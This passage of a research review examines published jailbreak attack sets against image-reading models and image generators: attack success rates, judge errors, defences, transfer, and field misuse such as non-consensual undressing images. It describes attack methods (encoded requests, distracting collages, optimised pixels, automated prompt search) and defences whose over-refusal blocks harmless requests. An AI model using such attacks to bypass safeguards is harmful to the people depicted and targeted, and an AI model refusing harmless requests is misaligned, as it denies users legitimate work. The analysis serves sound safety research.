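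With this stricter definition, their main comparison covers ten models. These are the success rates, in percent, of five black-box attacks on three commercial models from 2025:

| Kind of attack | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text shown as a picture | 4.2 | 4.2 | 15.8 |
| Related image | 5.1 | 2.9 | 24.2 |
| Meaning split between image and text | 5.1 | 0.5 | 30.6 |
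| Collage that distracts the model | 9.7 | 14.3 | 32.0 |
| Request concealed by encoding | 15.3 | 7.5 | 50.7 |

The simplest attack, text shown as a picture, had become fairly weak against these models, though it still worked 51.3% of the time on GLM-4.1V, a small open-weight model. *OmniSafeBench-MM* suggests that open models often lack the filters that companies put around their own. Attacks that make the model reassemble a hidden request did better on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, but no single attack was best on every model. Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant to split meanings than Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, but less resistant to collages than GPT-5, so a ranking of models depends on which attacks the benchmark includes.

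White-box attacks appear only in a separate test on MiniGPT-4, an older open model, where their success rates ranged from 15.4% to 62.9%. Most failures were answers with too little detail. *OmniSafeBench-MM* notes that the model may have retained some caution or may have been unable to write anything more specific. A more capable model with the same safeguards might have filled in the details.

Defences were just as uneven across attacks. On GPT-4o, a filter called JailGuard cut the collage attack's success rate from 23% to 3.1%, but lowered the encoded attack's only from 56.6% to 56.1%. Another filter, QGuard, stopped almost all of the encoded attacks but few of the collages. A developer who tested either filter against only one kind of attack could badly misjudge it, which is a fairly strong reason to give defenders a varied collection of attacks.

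Filters can also make a model less useful. Weng and colleagues found that adding JailGuard to Qwen-VL halved its score on ordinary picture tasks, from 0.492 to 0.246. A benchmark that measures only harmful answers would give a perfect score to a filter that blocks everything.

### From a laboratory result to the news

Zimmerman (2026), in *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards*, announced a study of optimised pixel changes for Florida International University. He opens by warning that a picture of a panda could act as a "skeleton key" to a business's AI agent. The experiment he describes tested BLIP-2, an open model from 2023 that researchers often use. The team altered images with an algorithm and found that the altered images nearly doubled the number of harmful answers.

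The announcement gives neither the starting rate nor the final one, so "nearly doubled" could mean a rise from 2% to 4% or from 40% to 80%. It also reports no test on a deployed business agent or a current commercial model. Such products often have filters that a bare research model lacks, and an image optimised for one model may not work on another.

The finding is plausible because InstructBlip, on which Weng and colleagues found that optimised images did much better than a blank one, is built on BLIP-2. But the same kinds of image raised Qwen-VL's rate of harmful answers only from 4.5% to at most 13%, so the effect varied greatly even among old open models. Hadi Amini, one of the researchers, advises businesses to limit the sensitive material they give to AI systems and to check what safeguards a product has. This is sensible whether or not the panda image would work on those systems.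 The study shows that developers who build on small open models should test them with altered images, but it gives little evidence of how often such an image would succeed against the assistants that most people use.

### Success rates and resilience gaps

Most of these results are attack success rates ($ASR$), which include harmful answers that the model would have given without the attack. The resilience gap, $ASR - B$, removes these by subtracting $B$, the share of harmful answers to the plain seeds.

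In the text-only v1.0 benchmark by Maple and colleagues, $B$ was 11.08% and the gap was 7.57 points. So even without an attack, the judge counted harmful answers at more than half the rate it did under attack.

The success rate and the gap can rank the same hazards very differently. Under attack, 16.67% of answers about violent crime were harmful, slightly fewer than the 17.67% for sexual content. But only 1.56% of answers to plain requests about violent crime were harmful, so the gap was 15.11 points, the largest of any hazard. For sexual content, 20.31% of answers to plain requests were harmful, so the gap was −2.64 points. The success rate is more useful for finding out how much harmful material a model produces, and the gap for finding out how much the attacks changed.

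Some of these percentages rest on very few answers. Maple and colleagues used 24 seeds per hazard and eight models, which makes 192 plain answers for each hazard, so the 1.56% baseline for violent crime is three answers. Three more would have doubled it, although the gap would still have been large.

Neither measure gives the chance that a determined attacker will succeed. Goel and colleagues point out that an attacker needs to succeed only once. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 20 attempts would be $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that refuses a request once is likely to refuse it again, but a model with a low success rate per attempt can still be quite vulnerable to repeated attacks.

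### Models that did better under attack

Three of the eight models in the v1.0 test (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer harmful answers to disguised requests than to plain ones. GPT-OSS 120B had a small positive gap of 3.3 points. The three smallest models had an average gap of about 21 points, so the five larger ones must have averaged about zero, and the overall average of 7.57 points doesn't describe either group well.

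Three small models are too few to show that size protects a model. The gap for one of them, Qwen 2.5 7B, may also be too high, because Maple and colleagues used that model both to generate prompts for one attack and to choose the most effective settings for the attacks.

Maple and colleagues offer several explanations for the negative gaps but can't tell from their data which are correct. The models may have recognised the disguise and refused because of it. That would be a kind of real resistance, but a model that refuses anything resembling role-play would also refuse a novelist's request for help with a harmless scene. The models may instead have failed to understand the disguised request, like the image models that couldn't follow the text in a picture. Or they may have given harmful answers in an encoded form that the judge couldn't read. The settings for generating answers might also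 have contributed.

The results by type of attack also leave open whether a model resisted an attack or failed to understand it. Role-play and templates succeeded 35.7% of the time, while encodings, direct commands to ignore the rules, and small changes to the wording each succeeded 12.0% to 14.9% of the time. Maple and colleagues note that an encoded request works only if the model can decode it. A model that can't decode the request looks safe because it doesn't understand what is being asked.

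The choice of seeds may also have contributed. In a trial, each seed had drawn at least two answers that the benchmark's own judge marked unsafe. This selection may have favoured plain requests whose answers the judge tends to flag, which would raise $B$ and lower the gap. Seed choice probably isn't the full explanation, since the small models had large gaps on the same seeds.

A tester could separate some of these explanations by sending harmless requests in the same disguises. Refusals would show that the model is reacting to the disguise, and correct answers would show that it can at least interpret the disguised request. Maple and colleagues say they may test the two kinds of refusal separately in future.

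### How far to trust the judge

All of these numbers depend on the judge. Maple and colleagues report that theirs, a group of language models working in stages, passed 16.4% of harmful answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe answers as harmful. If $t$ is the true share of harmful answers, $m$ the share of harmful answers that the judge misses and $p$ the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags, then the share it flags in total is

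$$f = (1 - m)\,t + p\,(1 - t) = p + (1 - m - p)\,t$$

With the reported error rates, this becomes $f = 0.379 + 0.457t$. Even if every answer were safe, the judge would flag 37.9% of them. Yet it flagged only 18.65% of answers to attacks and 11.08% of answers to plain requests. A rate of 18.65% would require the true share of harmful answers to be −42%, which is impossible.

The error rates must therefore come from answers that were harder to judge than most in the benchmark. Maple and colleagues don't say directly which answers they used, but they probably used the 859 that people had labelled to compare and tune possible judges. These came from 15 seeds, ten attacks and 12 models, so they were all answers to attacks. Maple and colleagues blame the high error rates on the difficulty of judging such answers, which may be encoded or told as a story.

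This explains why the rates don't fit the plain requests, but the rates for attacks in the benchmark itself were also below the 37.9% floor. One likely reason is that the benchmark contained more plain refusals, which are easy to recognise and which the judge checks for first. The labelled answers also came from a different group of models and from seeds that Maple and colleagues used while choosing attack settings, so they may have included more borderline cases.

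Suppose, as an invented example, that the judge flags 18.65% of 1,000 answers to attacks, never flags a plain refusal, and makes errors at the reported rates on everything else. If 600 of the answers are plain refusals, about 76 of the 1,000 are truly harmful. If 750 are plain refusals, about 201 are. The same headline figure could therefore reflect a true rate of 7.6% or 20.1%, and outsiders can't tell which is closer without knowing how many answers are plain refusals.

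Maple and colleagues accept that readers shouldn't treat the absolute rates as precise. They trust grades that compare each model with a reference model more, because errors that affect both equally partly cancel out. Errors also partly cancel out in the resilience gap. If the error rates $m$ and $p$ are the same for plain and disguised requests, the measured gap is $(1 - m - p)$ times the true one, so it is too small but has the right sign.

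But the judge's error rates probably differ between plain and disguised requests, because disguised requests lead to stranger answers. In an extreme case, every answer could be safe, and the judge could wrongly flag 11.08% of the answers to plain requests and 18.65% of the answers to disguised ones. The measured gap would then be 7.57 points even though no attack succeeded. That almost certainly didn't happen, but wrong flags could explain part of the gap. If the judge instead missed more harmful answers to disguised requests, the true gap would be larger than the measured one.

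Choosing a better judge means trading missed harmful answers against false alarms. Goel and colleagues compared five candidates for v0.5. One wrongly flagged only 1.3% of safe answers but missed 84.8% of harmful ones. Another missed only 11.4% of harmful answers but flagged 75.9% of safe ones. They chose one that missed 17.1% and wrongly flagged 29.7%, because they considered a missed harmful answer worse than a false alarm. That priority is reasonable for a safety test, but it tends to make models look less safe than they are.

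Goel and colleagues' judge for images seemed much better, missing 5.5% of harmful answers and wrongly flagging 9.0% of safe ones, but they measured this only on answers to the plain prompts. The same underlying model had made far more errors on text attacks, and nobody measured its errors on image attacks. They also gave the judge a human-written description of each picture instead of the picture itself, because many models had trouble understanding the images. That works for a picture of a bottle of bleach, but a description would leave out pixel changes that people can't see. The fall from 83.25% to 57.98% is good evidence that the tactics had some effect, but much weaker evidence of how large that effect was.

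Human labels have limits too. Nine people independently labelled a first set of 40 answers for v1.0, and they agreed closely on whether an answer was harmful, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed less about the reasons, scoring 0.54 on whether an answer treated the harmful act as acceptable and 0.63 on whether it gave real help. One person then labelled the remaining 819 answers alone. A larger set with several people labelling each answer would help, as would a random sample of the benchmark's own answers, both with and without an attack. Someone outside MLCommons could do this labelling, but only with access to the raw answers, because totals don't show which verdicts were wrong.

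## What happens to an attack set after publication

A published attack set stays the same while models change. People who want to misuse the set want to know whether its attacks work on models the researchers never tested, including newer ones. When a new model resists the set, testers want to know whether the model is safer in general or its developer only trained it to resist those attacks.

### Transfer to other models

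An attack transfers if it also works on models that its maker didn't use to develop it. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, looked for transfer among more than 40 open models. They optimised a single picture until it made a model give harmful, usable answers to many different requests, then showed the picture to other models. They attacked 30 models individually and three groups of eight, with the models in each group attacked together.

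The adversarial images always worked on the models they were made to attack, including all eight models when the target was a group. They had almost no effect on any other model, even one that shared its image encoder or language model with a target.

Schaeffer and colleagues then tested nearly identical models. They took four with the same starting parameters, three of which had received extra training data, and optimised a picture against the fourth. On a scale of how harmful and usable the answers were, the picture raised the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% for the model they attacked. In another test, they optimised a picture against a model that had gone through its training data once. After the same model had gone through the data three times, the picture raised its score only from 30% to about 40%. Pictures transferred almost fully only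 when they were optimised against eight nearly identical models at once, and even those pictures failed on a model with a different sequence of training stages.

These were open models from 2024 or earlier, and Schaeffer and colleagues say they haven't ruled out transferable image attacks, which a better optimisation method might find. But if the result holds, a published image file is dangerous mainly to the model it targets and that model's close relatives. A company that keeps training its hosted model may disable the file without trying to, while a school that runs an unchanged copy of an open-weight model gets no such protection. An attacker who has the program that made the image can also make new ones for any model they can download.

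Attacks that people can read seem to transfer much better. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) picked text prompts that had worked on four small open models and tried them on ten other models, some larger, newer or proprietary. Their most effective selection drew harmful answers 81.8% of the time. One likely reason is that a role-play or a persuasive story exploits something most models learn from human writing, while an optimised picture exploits the exact weights of one model. If so, pictures that contain a legible request should transfer more like text than like optimised pictures.

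### The same prompts on the next generation

*Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2025), a study by the data company Appen, tested legible attacks on successive models. Twenty-six experienced red-teamers wrote 726 prompts aimed at illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour. Half combined text with an image, and each of these had a text-only counterpart using the same strategy. In May and June 2025, the team sent all the prompts to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Pixtral 12B and Qwen VL Plus. Seventeen people then rated the answers from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful), without knowing which model each came from.

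The team later sent the identical prompts to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni, and twelve people rated the new answers. The two rounds produced 82,256 ratings. The table shows the percentage of ratings that found harm, first for the older model and then for its successor:

| Family | Any harm | Moderate harm or worse | Any harm, text only | Any harm, with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
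| GPT | 19 → 27 | 15 → 13 | 30 → 26 | 8 → 27 |
| Claude | 11 → 19 | 6 → 8 | 14 → 20 | 7 → 19 |
| Pixtral | 62 → 55 | 53 → 43 | 64 → 60 | 61 → 50 |
| Qwen | 39 → 34 | 31 → 27 | 32 → 33 | 45 → 35 |

By the team's own measure, which counts any harm, the GPT and Claude models became less safe and the Pixtral and Qwen models became somewhat safer. The ranking barely changed, with Claude still the safest and Pixtral still the most vulnerable. So a fixed set of attacks doesn't always become less effective as developers release new models.

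The result for GPT depends on the lowest category of harm. The share of "mildly harmful" ratings rose from 4% to 14%, while the share of worse ratings fell. Bare refusals accounted for 63% of GPT-4o's ratings but 0.4% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 usually wrote a harmless reply instead, and a longer reply gives a rater more to object to. The change of raters may also have contributed, since raters disagreed most often about whether an answer was harmless or mildly harmful. Claude's rise is a little harder to explain this way, because its share of moderate or worse ratings rose too.

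Bare refusals made up 13% of the ratings for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and under 2% for its successor, far fewer than for GPT-4o. These counts don't support the team's claim that Claude's low rates are due to frequent refusals.

Ford and colleagues had expected images to make attacks more effective. In the first round, text-only attacks were more effective on three of the four models. In the second, attacks with and without images did about equally well on three models, and text-only attacks did better on Pixtral Large. This may be partly because 211 of the 363 prompts with images paired a harmless picture with harmful typed text, which a safeguard that reads text could still detect. Only 89 put the harmful words inside the picture.

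The largest change in the table is GPT's rise from 8% to 27% on prompts with images. Using a statistical model, the team estimates that GPT-4o gave a bare refusal to 83% of these prompts and 40% of the typed ones, so much of the rise probably came from OpenAI's move away from refusals. A tester who used only the typed prompts would have seen a small improvement and missed the rise.

The study can't show what publication does to an attack set. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, a month before the first paper, so the paper can't have influenced its training. The team put only a sample of its data online and had no comparable set of unpublished prompts. The red-teamers could also revise a prompt when one of the first four models refused it. This fitted the prompts to those models and would have made any successor look a little safer, whatever its developer had done.

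### Defences that bring success to zero

Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2024) found a much sharper decline when they looked at defences for older models. Their paper, *The VLLM Safety Paradox*, starts from the puzzle that simple attacks broke almost every model that reads images, yet simple defences stopped almost all of those attacks.

One of the defences gives the model extra training on a mixture of harmful and harmless examples. The other adds a protective instruction to each request. Guo and colleagues took these success rates, in percent, from the papers that introduced the defences:

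| Model | Defence | Attack set | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | Extra training | FigStep | 90.4 | 0 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | Extra training | FigStep | 93.6 | 0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | Instruction | MM-SafetyBench | 75.8 | 15.2 |
| CogVLM | Instruction | MM-SafetyBench | 83.6 | 1.4 |

FigStep shows harmful requests as text in pictures. The extra training used a different dataset, so the models had learned something that worked against attacks from another source, rather than just memorising FigStep's pictures. People who publish attacks hope for this result.

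The defended models had also learned to refuse harmless requests. Guo and colleagues asked them to describe safe images, and separately sent them questions already reworded to remove anything harmful. The models often refused both. Guo and colleagues call this over-prudence, and show most of the refusal rates in charts without exact figures. They also warn that removing the original images made some of the questions unanswerable, so the increase in refusals is more informative than the refusal rate itself.

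The scoring also made the defences look better. Many papers count an attack as a failure if the answer contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry". Guo and colleagues told three models to answer every question and then apologise. Measured attack success on FigStep fell almost to zero, though the instruction did nothing to stop harmful answers. On a set of ordinary questions, the apparent refusal rate rose from zero to nearly 100%. One of the models, InternVL2, was scored as refusing every question but gave almost as many correct answers as before. Guo and colleagues also compared phrase-matching with Llama Guard, a model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe, and the two agreed about as often as they would by chance.

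Some of the published sets also test very little about images. Guo and colleagues gave language models only the text of each prompt, without the picture. On VLSafe, which pairs harmful typed requests with ordinary photographs, one small model refused all but 0.7% of the requests. A developer could pass that test without making image inputs any safer.

Later researchers share the concern about refusals but give less direct evidence of how large the problem is. Maple and colleagues warn that developers may train models to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, and they recommend reading safety scores alongside capability scores. Bare refusals nearly disappeared in GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which suggests that the leading companies no longer rely on blanket refusal to resist attacks. But the Appen team sent no harmless prompts, so it couldn't measure how often the models refuse harmless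 requests.

### Training on the prompts and copying the judge

A developer can respond to a published attack set in three ways that may produce the same score on that set but have very different effects on safety. If it trains the model on the exact prompts, perhaps only the score improves. If it trains on the kind of attack, the model may also resist new examples, but wrongly refuse more requests. If it finds and repairs the underlying weakness, the model should also resist attacks that look quite different.

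*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) describes how patches to closed models make progress hard to track. When researchers report a new attack, the developer often adds a filter or trains against that attack, usually without announcing it. Rando and colleagues agree that this protects users. But researchers who repeat the test later can't tell whether the model has become more robust or has only been patched against that attack, and they often can't tell which version they are testing.

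Researchers would normally check for this with a held-out set, which contains examples the developer never saw. Rando and colleagues argue that such sets hardly exist anymore for language models, because training data may cover most of the internet and developers rarely disclose it. An attack posted in a paper's appendix may end up in training data by accident.

A public judge creates a separate problem because a developer can use it to filter the product's answers. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, 200 of them harmful, and the judge flags 170 of the harmful answers and 80 of the harmless ones. If the developer blocks every flagged answer, users lose 80 harmless answers and still receive 30 harmful ones. A tester who applies the same judge to the 750 answers that users receive will find no harmful ones.

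The filter makes the product in this example much safer, so the developer did nothing wrong by adding it. But the benchmark score is zero no matter how many harmful answers the judge misses. A tester needs a second judge that makes different mistakes, or people who read some of the answers. This is a good reason to keep the official judge private and let outsiders audit it.

### How long a benchmark stays useful

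McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) tried to score these dangers in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*. Their system, BenchRisk, rates how far people can rely on a benchmark for real decisions, such as whether to deploy a model. They read the public documentation of 26 benchmarks and listed 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users and 196 precautions against them.

Each failure has a severity $s$ between 0 and 1, and BenchRisk assumes it will happen unless the benchmark's makers take precautions. A precaution can reduce the severity by a share $m_s$, the likelihood by a share $m_l$, or both. It earns the benchmark

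$$s - s(1 - m_s)(1 - m_l)$$

points. One failure, with a severity of 0.8, is that developers can run the benchmark as often as they like and adjust their models until they score well. Restricting access cuts the likelihood by 70% and leaves the severity alone, so it earns 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.56 points. BenchRisk adds up the points in each of five categories and converts the totals to a scale from 0 to 100.

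One category, longevity, measures how well a benchmark keeps its value over time. Twenty of the 26 benchmarks scored 11 or lower. The public version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, scored 9, while the private version scored 52. AILuminate scored highest, at 75, partly because its makers keep their judge private. McGregor and colleagues blame the low scores on the goals of academic researchers, who are encouraged by conferences to publish data so that others can reproduce their results.

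Experts assign the longevity scores and award points for secrecy, so the high scores of private benchmarks are unsurprising. McGregor and some of his colleagues also helped make AILuminate. When five of them separately scored another benchmark, they agreed only moderately (0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

McGregor and colleagues compared the scores with what happened to seven benchmarks after release. Models improved little on the private ARC-AGI set between 2019 and the middle of 2024, and faster on the other six. They say seven is far too few to draw conclusions from, and the ARC puzzles may just have been harder. Keeping the test set private didn't preserve it forever either, as models have since largely solved the original ARC puzzles.

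Most of these benchmarks measure abilities or ordinary safety and contain no jailbreaks. An attack set's short useful life isn't always bad, because a set also becomes a poor test if developers learn from it and that kind of attack stops working. BenchRisk can't distinguish such a set from one that developers have merely memorised, since it scores the precautions and not the models. McGregor and colleagues also don't want every benchmark to become private, because researchers trying to improve models learn more from prompts they can inspect.

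### Replacing the prompts

Guo and colleagues predict a cycle in which researchers collect a benchmark, developers defend against it completely, and researchers collect another. Zhang and colleagues try to make each new benchmark easier to produce. They start with 200 plain harmful requests from HarmBench, an existing benchmark, and apply published attack programs to them, using four small open models to develop the prompts. They test the resulting large pool of prompts on the same four models and keep those that break the most models. To make a new edition, they can add newer models or attacks, or rerun the process with different random choices.

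A published attack set lets every model be tested on the same prompts, which makes comparisons fairer than running a separate attack against each model. The success rate also depends heavily on how the prompts are selected. Prompts that had broken the most development models succeeded 81.8% of the time on the ten test models, compared with 53.1% for prompts chosen at random from the pool. The plain HarmBench requests drew harmful answers 18.4% of the time.

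Zhang and colleagues also measured separability, the share of model pairs that a benchmark can tell apart with confidence. The attack set with the highest success rate separated 71.1% of pairs. Another set, which spread its prompts more evenly over the 200 requests, had a lower success rate (73.3%) but separated 84.4%. A more dangerous set of prompts therefore isn't always a better test. The plain requests separated 75.6%, slightly more than the most successful attack set, but they can't replace the attacks because they measure ordinary safety rather than resistance to attack.

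Fresh prompts protect against memorisation, but less against a developer who trains on the same kind of attack. If the program that generates them is public, a developer can run it, train on thousands of its prompts, and do well on the next edition too. To prevent this, the benchmark's makers would have to keep adding new kinds of attack and perhaps keep some of them private.

Renewal also makes it harder to decide what to release. The method is useful because prompts developed on small, free models also work on large commercial ones, which would help a misuser just as much. Each new edition replaces attacks that developers have blocked with ones they haven't. A laboratory could avoid most of this danger by running the program itself, publishing the scores, and sharing the prompts only with approved testers.

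Zhang and colleagues tested only text and left multimodal prompts for later work. Their method might well extend to images that people can read, such as a picture of a written request. It would probably fail for optimised images unless somebody finds a way to make them transfer between models, because success on the development models would be a poor predictor of success on others.

### How to isolate the effect of release

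None of the experiments above separates the effect of publishing an attack set from other changes between one model and the next. Doing so would require testing attacks from one source, some published and some held out, on models from before and after publication.

Suppose a team writes 400 attack prompts, with and without images, and chooses 200 at random to publish. It tests all 400 on a company's current model and again on the next model that the company trains after the release. If $P_0$ and $P_1$ are the success rates of the published prompts before and after, and $H_0$ and $H_1$ are those of the held-out prompts, then

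$$\text{effect of release} = (P_0 - P_1) - (H_0 - H_1)$$

If the success rate falls from 40% to 10% for the published prompts and from 40% to 25% for the held-out ones, the effect of publication is 15 points. With 200 prompts in each half, the margin of error would be roughly 12 points either way, so the team would want more prompts or several pairs of models.

The 15-point gap would measure only how much better the new model resists the published prompts than similar unpublished ones. The 15-point fall in the held-out prompts' success rate might reflect general progress, or the developer might have used the published half to improve defenses against all prompts of that kind. To find out, the team could publish every prompt of some kinds and none of others. If resistance then improved for new prompts of the published kinds but not for the withheld kinds, publication probably taught the developer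 something useful.

The team would have to keep the held-out prompts away from the developer, which is difficult because a company can record any prompt sent to its hosted models. The team can avoid this problem with open-weight models by running them on its own computers. It would also need harmless requests disguised in the same ways, and a private judge.

Some of the material for such a study already exists. Researchers could reasonably start by comparing AILuminate's public and private prompts on models from before and after its release, though the prompts are mostly plain requests and the result might not hold for jailbreaks. McGregor and colleagues also cite Haimes and colleagues (2024) on "retro-holdouts", new test sets that researchers build after a benchmark is published to stand in for its held-out half. The same approach could work for attack sets already published in full, provided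 the new attacks were as difficult as the old ones.

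## Misuse in the field and reports to developers

Laboratory tests show what a published attack could do, but not whether anyone uses it to cause harm. News coverage often treats three claims as one: that somebody misused a model, that they needed a jailbreak, and that they took the jailbreak from published research. Plenty of evidence shows that people misuse models, and some shows that they use jailbreaks. It is much harder to show that someone who misused a model got the jailbreak from published research, though only this would be direct evidence against publishing.

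### Misuse without a jailbreak

In early January 2026, users of the social network X discovered that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, would undress people in photographs. They seem to have got these images simply by asking for them. JCNET's *Além de Grok, ChatGPT também tira roupa de pessoas sem permissão* (2026) cites an analysis by Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher, who found that Grok was making 6,700 sexually suggestive or nude images an hour on 5 and 6 January, or about 160,000 a day.

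Outsiders could count Grok's images because it posted them publicly. ChatGPT also changed people's clothes to swimwear when a reporter tested it, but it shows its images only to the user, so outsiders can't measure how often this happens.

According to IBTimes UK's *One Prompt Was Enough to 'Undress' Women and Children*, the European non-profit AI Forensics put decoy image editors on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The decoys recorded what users asked for but never produced an image. In seven days they received more than 1,000 requests, of which 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were attempts to undress someone, which is about 61% of all requests. These figures count requests, not people, and some users may have tried several times because they never got an image.

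AI Forensics also tested the nine most popular image-editing models on the site with the same plain request to undress a person, and seven complied. A published jailbreak adds nothing where a model already complies, so the case for withholding attacks is strongest for models with working safeguards.

Public counts miss much of this material. Infobae's *Un método de ataque logró que ChatGPT generara desnudos en el 13%* (2026) describes a Google study of internet users in three countries, which found that people share much of it in private messages or keep it in private cloud storage. Of those who admitted making nude images with AI, 20% said they did it for fun or as a joke, and about a third said they were experimenting. People have reasons to play down their motives, but if many of them are as casual as they claim, even a small obstacle might deter them, and a ready-made jailbreak prompt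 would remove that obstacle.

### Jailbreaks in circulation

There is also evidence that people look for ways around safeguards and share them. Shopifreaks' *Google and OpenAI chatbots strip women in photos to bikinis* (2025) reports that users of a Reddit forum about jailbreaking ChatGPT traded tips for making such images until Reddit banned the forum.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave relay more alarming reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and planning attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't say whether the techniques came from research papers, forums or trial and error.

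Prompts posted on social media can keep working for weeks. AI or Not's *92% of Leading AI Image Generation Models Generate Fake Government IDs* (2026) reports a test of prompts that had been circulating on X since late April. By early June, the company had tried them on 16 commercial image models and obtained fake identity documents in 69 of 75 attempts. AI or Not sells software that detects AI-generated content, so it benefits from alarming results. Its test doesn't show that anyone used the prompts to commit fraud. Several models complied through their ordinary apps without a technical workaround, so the prompts may have contributed little to some of the 69 successes.

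Researchers sometimes adapt prompts that the public is already sharing. Mindgard, a British AI security company, started with a prompt that people had shared widely because it produced funny pictures. According to the BBC's account in MyJoyOnline's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, Mindgard altered the prompt slightly and ChatGPT then produced gory and sexualised images. The BBC didn't publish the altered prompt, but because the changes were small, other users may well have found something similar by accident.

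In all these reports, the pictures are either what the user wanted to generate or ordinary photographs the user wanted to edit. None of the reports describes someone hiding a request inside a picture or altering its pixels to get past a safeguard. This is weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because people who report misuse usually see the harmful result but not the input that produced it.

Developers are in a better position to find out, because a company that hosts a model could search its logs for prompts from a published attack set and compare the months before and after release. If 10 accounts used a distinctive template in the month before publication and 300 did in the month after, the paper would be the likely source, unless a forum had posted the same template at about the same time. Optimised images would be easier to trace, since a copied file is identical to the original.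 The search would miss people who reworded the prompts, made their own images with the published code, or ran an open-weight model on their own computer.

Even a complete search would leave marginal uplift uncertain, because someone who copied a published attack might otherwise have found another. One of Barton-Cooper and Gleave's own projects suggests that this is often possible. The researchers combined simple, already public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many different harmful requests, in two of the four leading models they tested. One more published technique probably adds little for those two models, but it could matter more for the other two.

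### An automated attack on commercial image generators

In *RISE*, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) at White Circle, an AI security company, tested how well commercial image generators resist repeated automated attacks. One language model wrote prompts, another model scored the resulting pictures, and the program used the scores to improve its general approach. The attack required only black-box access. The model that wrote the prompts was free to download, and someone else had already removed its tendency to refuse.

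The main test was whether the program could get images of female nudity, which all the companies prohibit. For each model, the team spent 2,500 image requests on searching for approaches and up to 1,500 more on using the best five. It sent every prompt three times and counted a success if at least one of the three pictures was explicit. These are the percentages of prompts that succeeded in the final stage:

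| Image generator | According to the automatic judge | Confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 (OpenAI) | 24.4 | 13.3 |
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 15.8 | 9.5 |
| GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI) | 5.1 | 3.3 |

The 13% figure in Infobae's headline is for DALL·E 3, a model from 2023, though the headline gives it as the rate for ChatGPT. The rate for GPT-Image-2, OpenAI's newer model, was about a quarter of that. The 13% figure is also a rate per prompt, not per image. If 13.3% of prompts produced at least one explicit image in three tries, as few as 4.4% of the images could have been explicit. The 1,500 requests cover at most 500 prompts, so the GPT-Image-2 result is based on at most about 16 successful prompts.

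Nudity was also one of the harder targets. On GPT-Image-2, Kharlapenko and colleagues estimate success rates of 19% for graphic violence and 31% for hateful images. They multiplied the judge's rate by the share of its verdicts that people confirmed in a sample, so these estimates are less certain than the nudity figures. People also disagreed more about what counted as a violation in these categories.

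### How human checks changed the numbers

Team members labelled about 1,300 pictures and counted only explicit violations, not borderline ones. Their agreement on nudity was moderate, between 0.46 and 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Labels from people outside White Circle would be more convincing, but these still exposed serious errors in the automatic judges that earlier researchers had used.

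NudeNet, a common nudity detector, found only 8% of the explicit DALL·E 3 images that people had identified. InternVL2, a general image-reading model, found 79%, but about two-thirds of the images it flagged were false alarms. The team's own judge, a Google model with detailed instructions, found 70%, and a third of its flags were false. People then reviewed the flagged images, which removed the false alarms but did not recover the explicit images that had been missed, so the confirmed rates in the table may be somewhat too low.

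These errors had made earlier attacks look much better than they were. When Kharlapenko and colleagues ran an attack called RPG-RT on DALL·E 3, the attack's detector counted successes on 17 of 33 prompts, but the team's judge found only three explicit images in 990 requests. The team also reran three other published attacks with reported successes, and human reviewers confirmed none of the results on DALL·E 3. The team had an interest in showing that its method beat the others, and it describes its reruns as "best effort" because some of the original data was private.

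The most useful result for deciding what to release comes from Kharlapenko and colleagues, who tried 2,048 attack prompts that other researchers had published under the name DREAM. About 0.8% worked on DALL·E 3, according to their judge, and none worked on GPT-Image-2. The prompts came from attacks on a much older open model, so they may never have worked on these products. Either way, a misuser who pasted them into either commercial generator would have got almost nothing.

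### What White Circle released and how the companies responded

Kharlapenko and colleagues plan to release the program that finds attacks, a local test system, and the judge's instructions for nudity, graphic violence and self-injury. They are withholding the approaches the program discovered, the final prompts, the unsafe images, and the judge's instructions for hate and suicide, which they consider easier to misuse.

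Their results suggest that the program they are releasing is more dangerous than the old prompts. Those prompts barely worked on the commercial models, but the program found new ones that worked on each model. Anyone who runs it can also write their own definition of hateful content. Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* (2026) reports that White Circle has already tested the successors to GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2 and found them much easier to get around, though it gives no figures.

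Running the program takes some skill, and a company can easily notice an account that sends thousands of mostly blocked requests. These obstacles would probably stop the casual users in Google's study, but not a determined group with several accounts. White Circle could have kept most of the benefit by giving the program to developers and independent testers first, then deciding on a public release after seeing whether the developers could block what it found.

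It is unclear what the companies did with the results. The paper says the team coordinates with affected vendors before publication. According to Infobae, White Circle shared its findings with some laboratories through mutual contacts, and OpenAI didn't answer questions from the news site Ars Technica. Watson adds that Google didn't initially answer either. Neither account mentions a fix, though the companies may have fixed the flaw without responding to journalists.

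### Where reports stall

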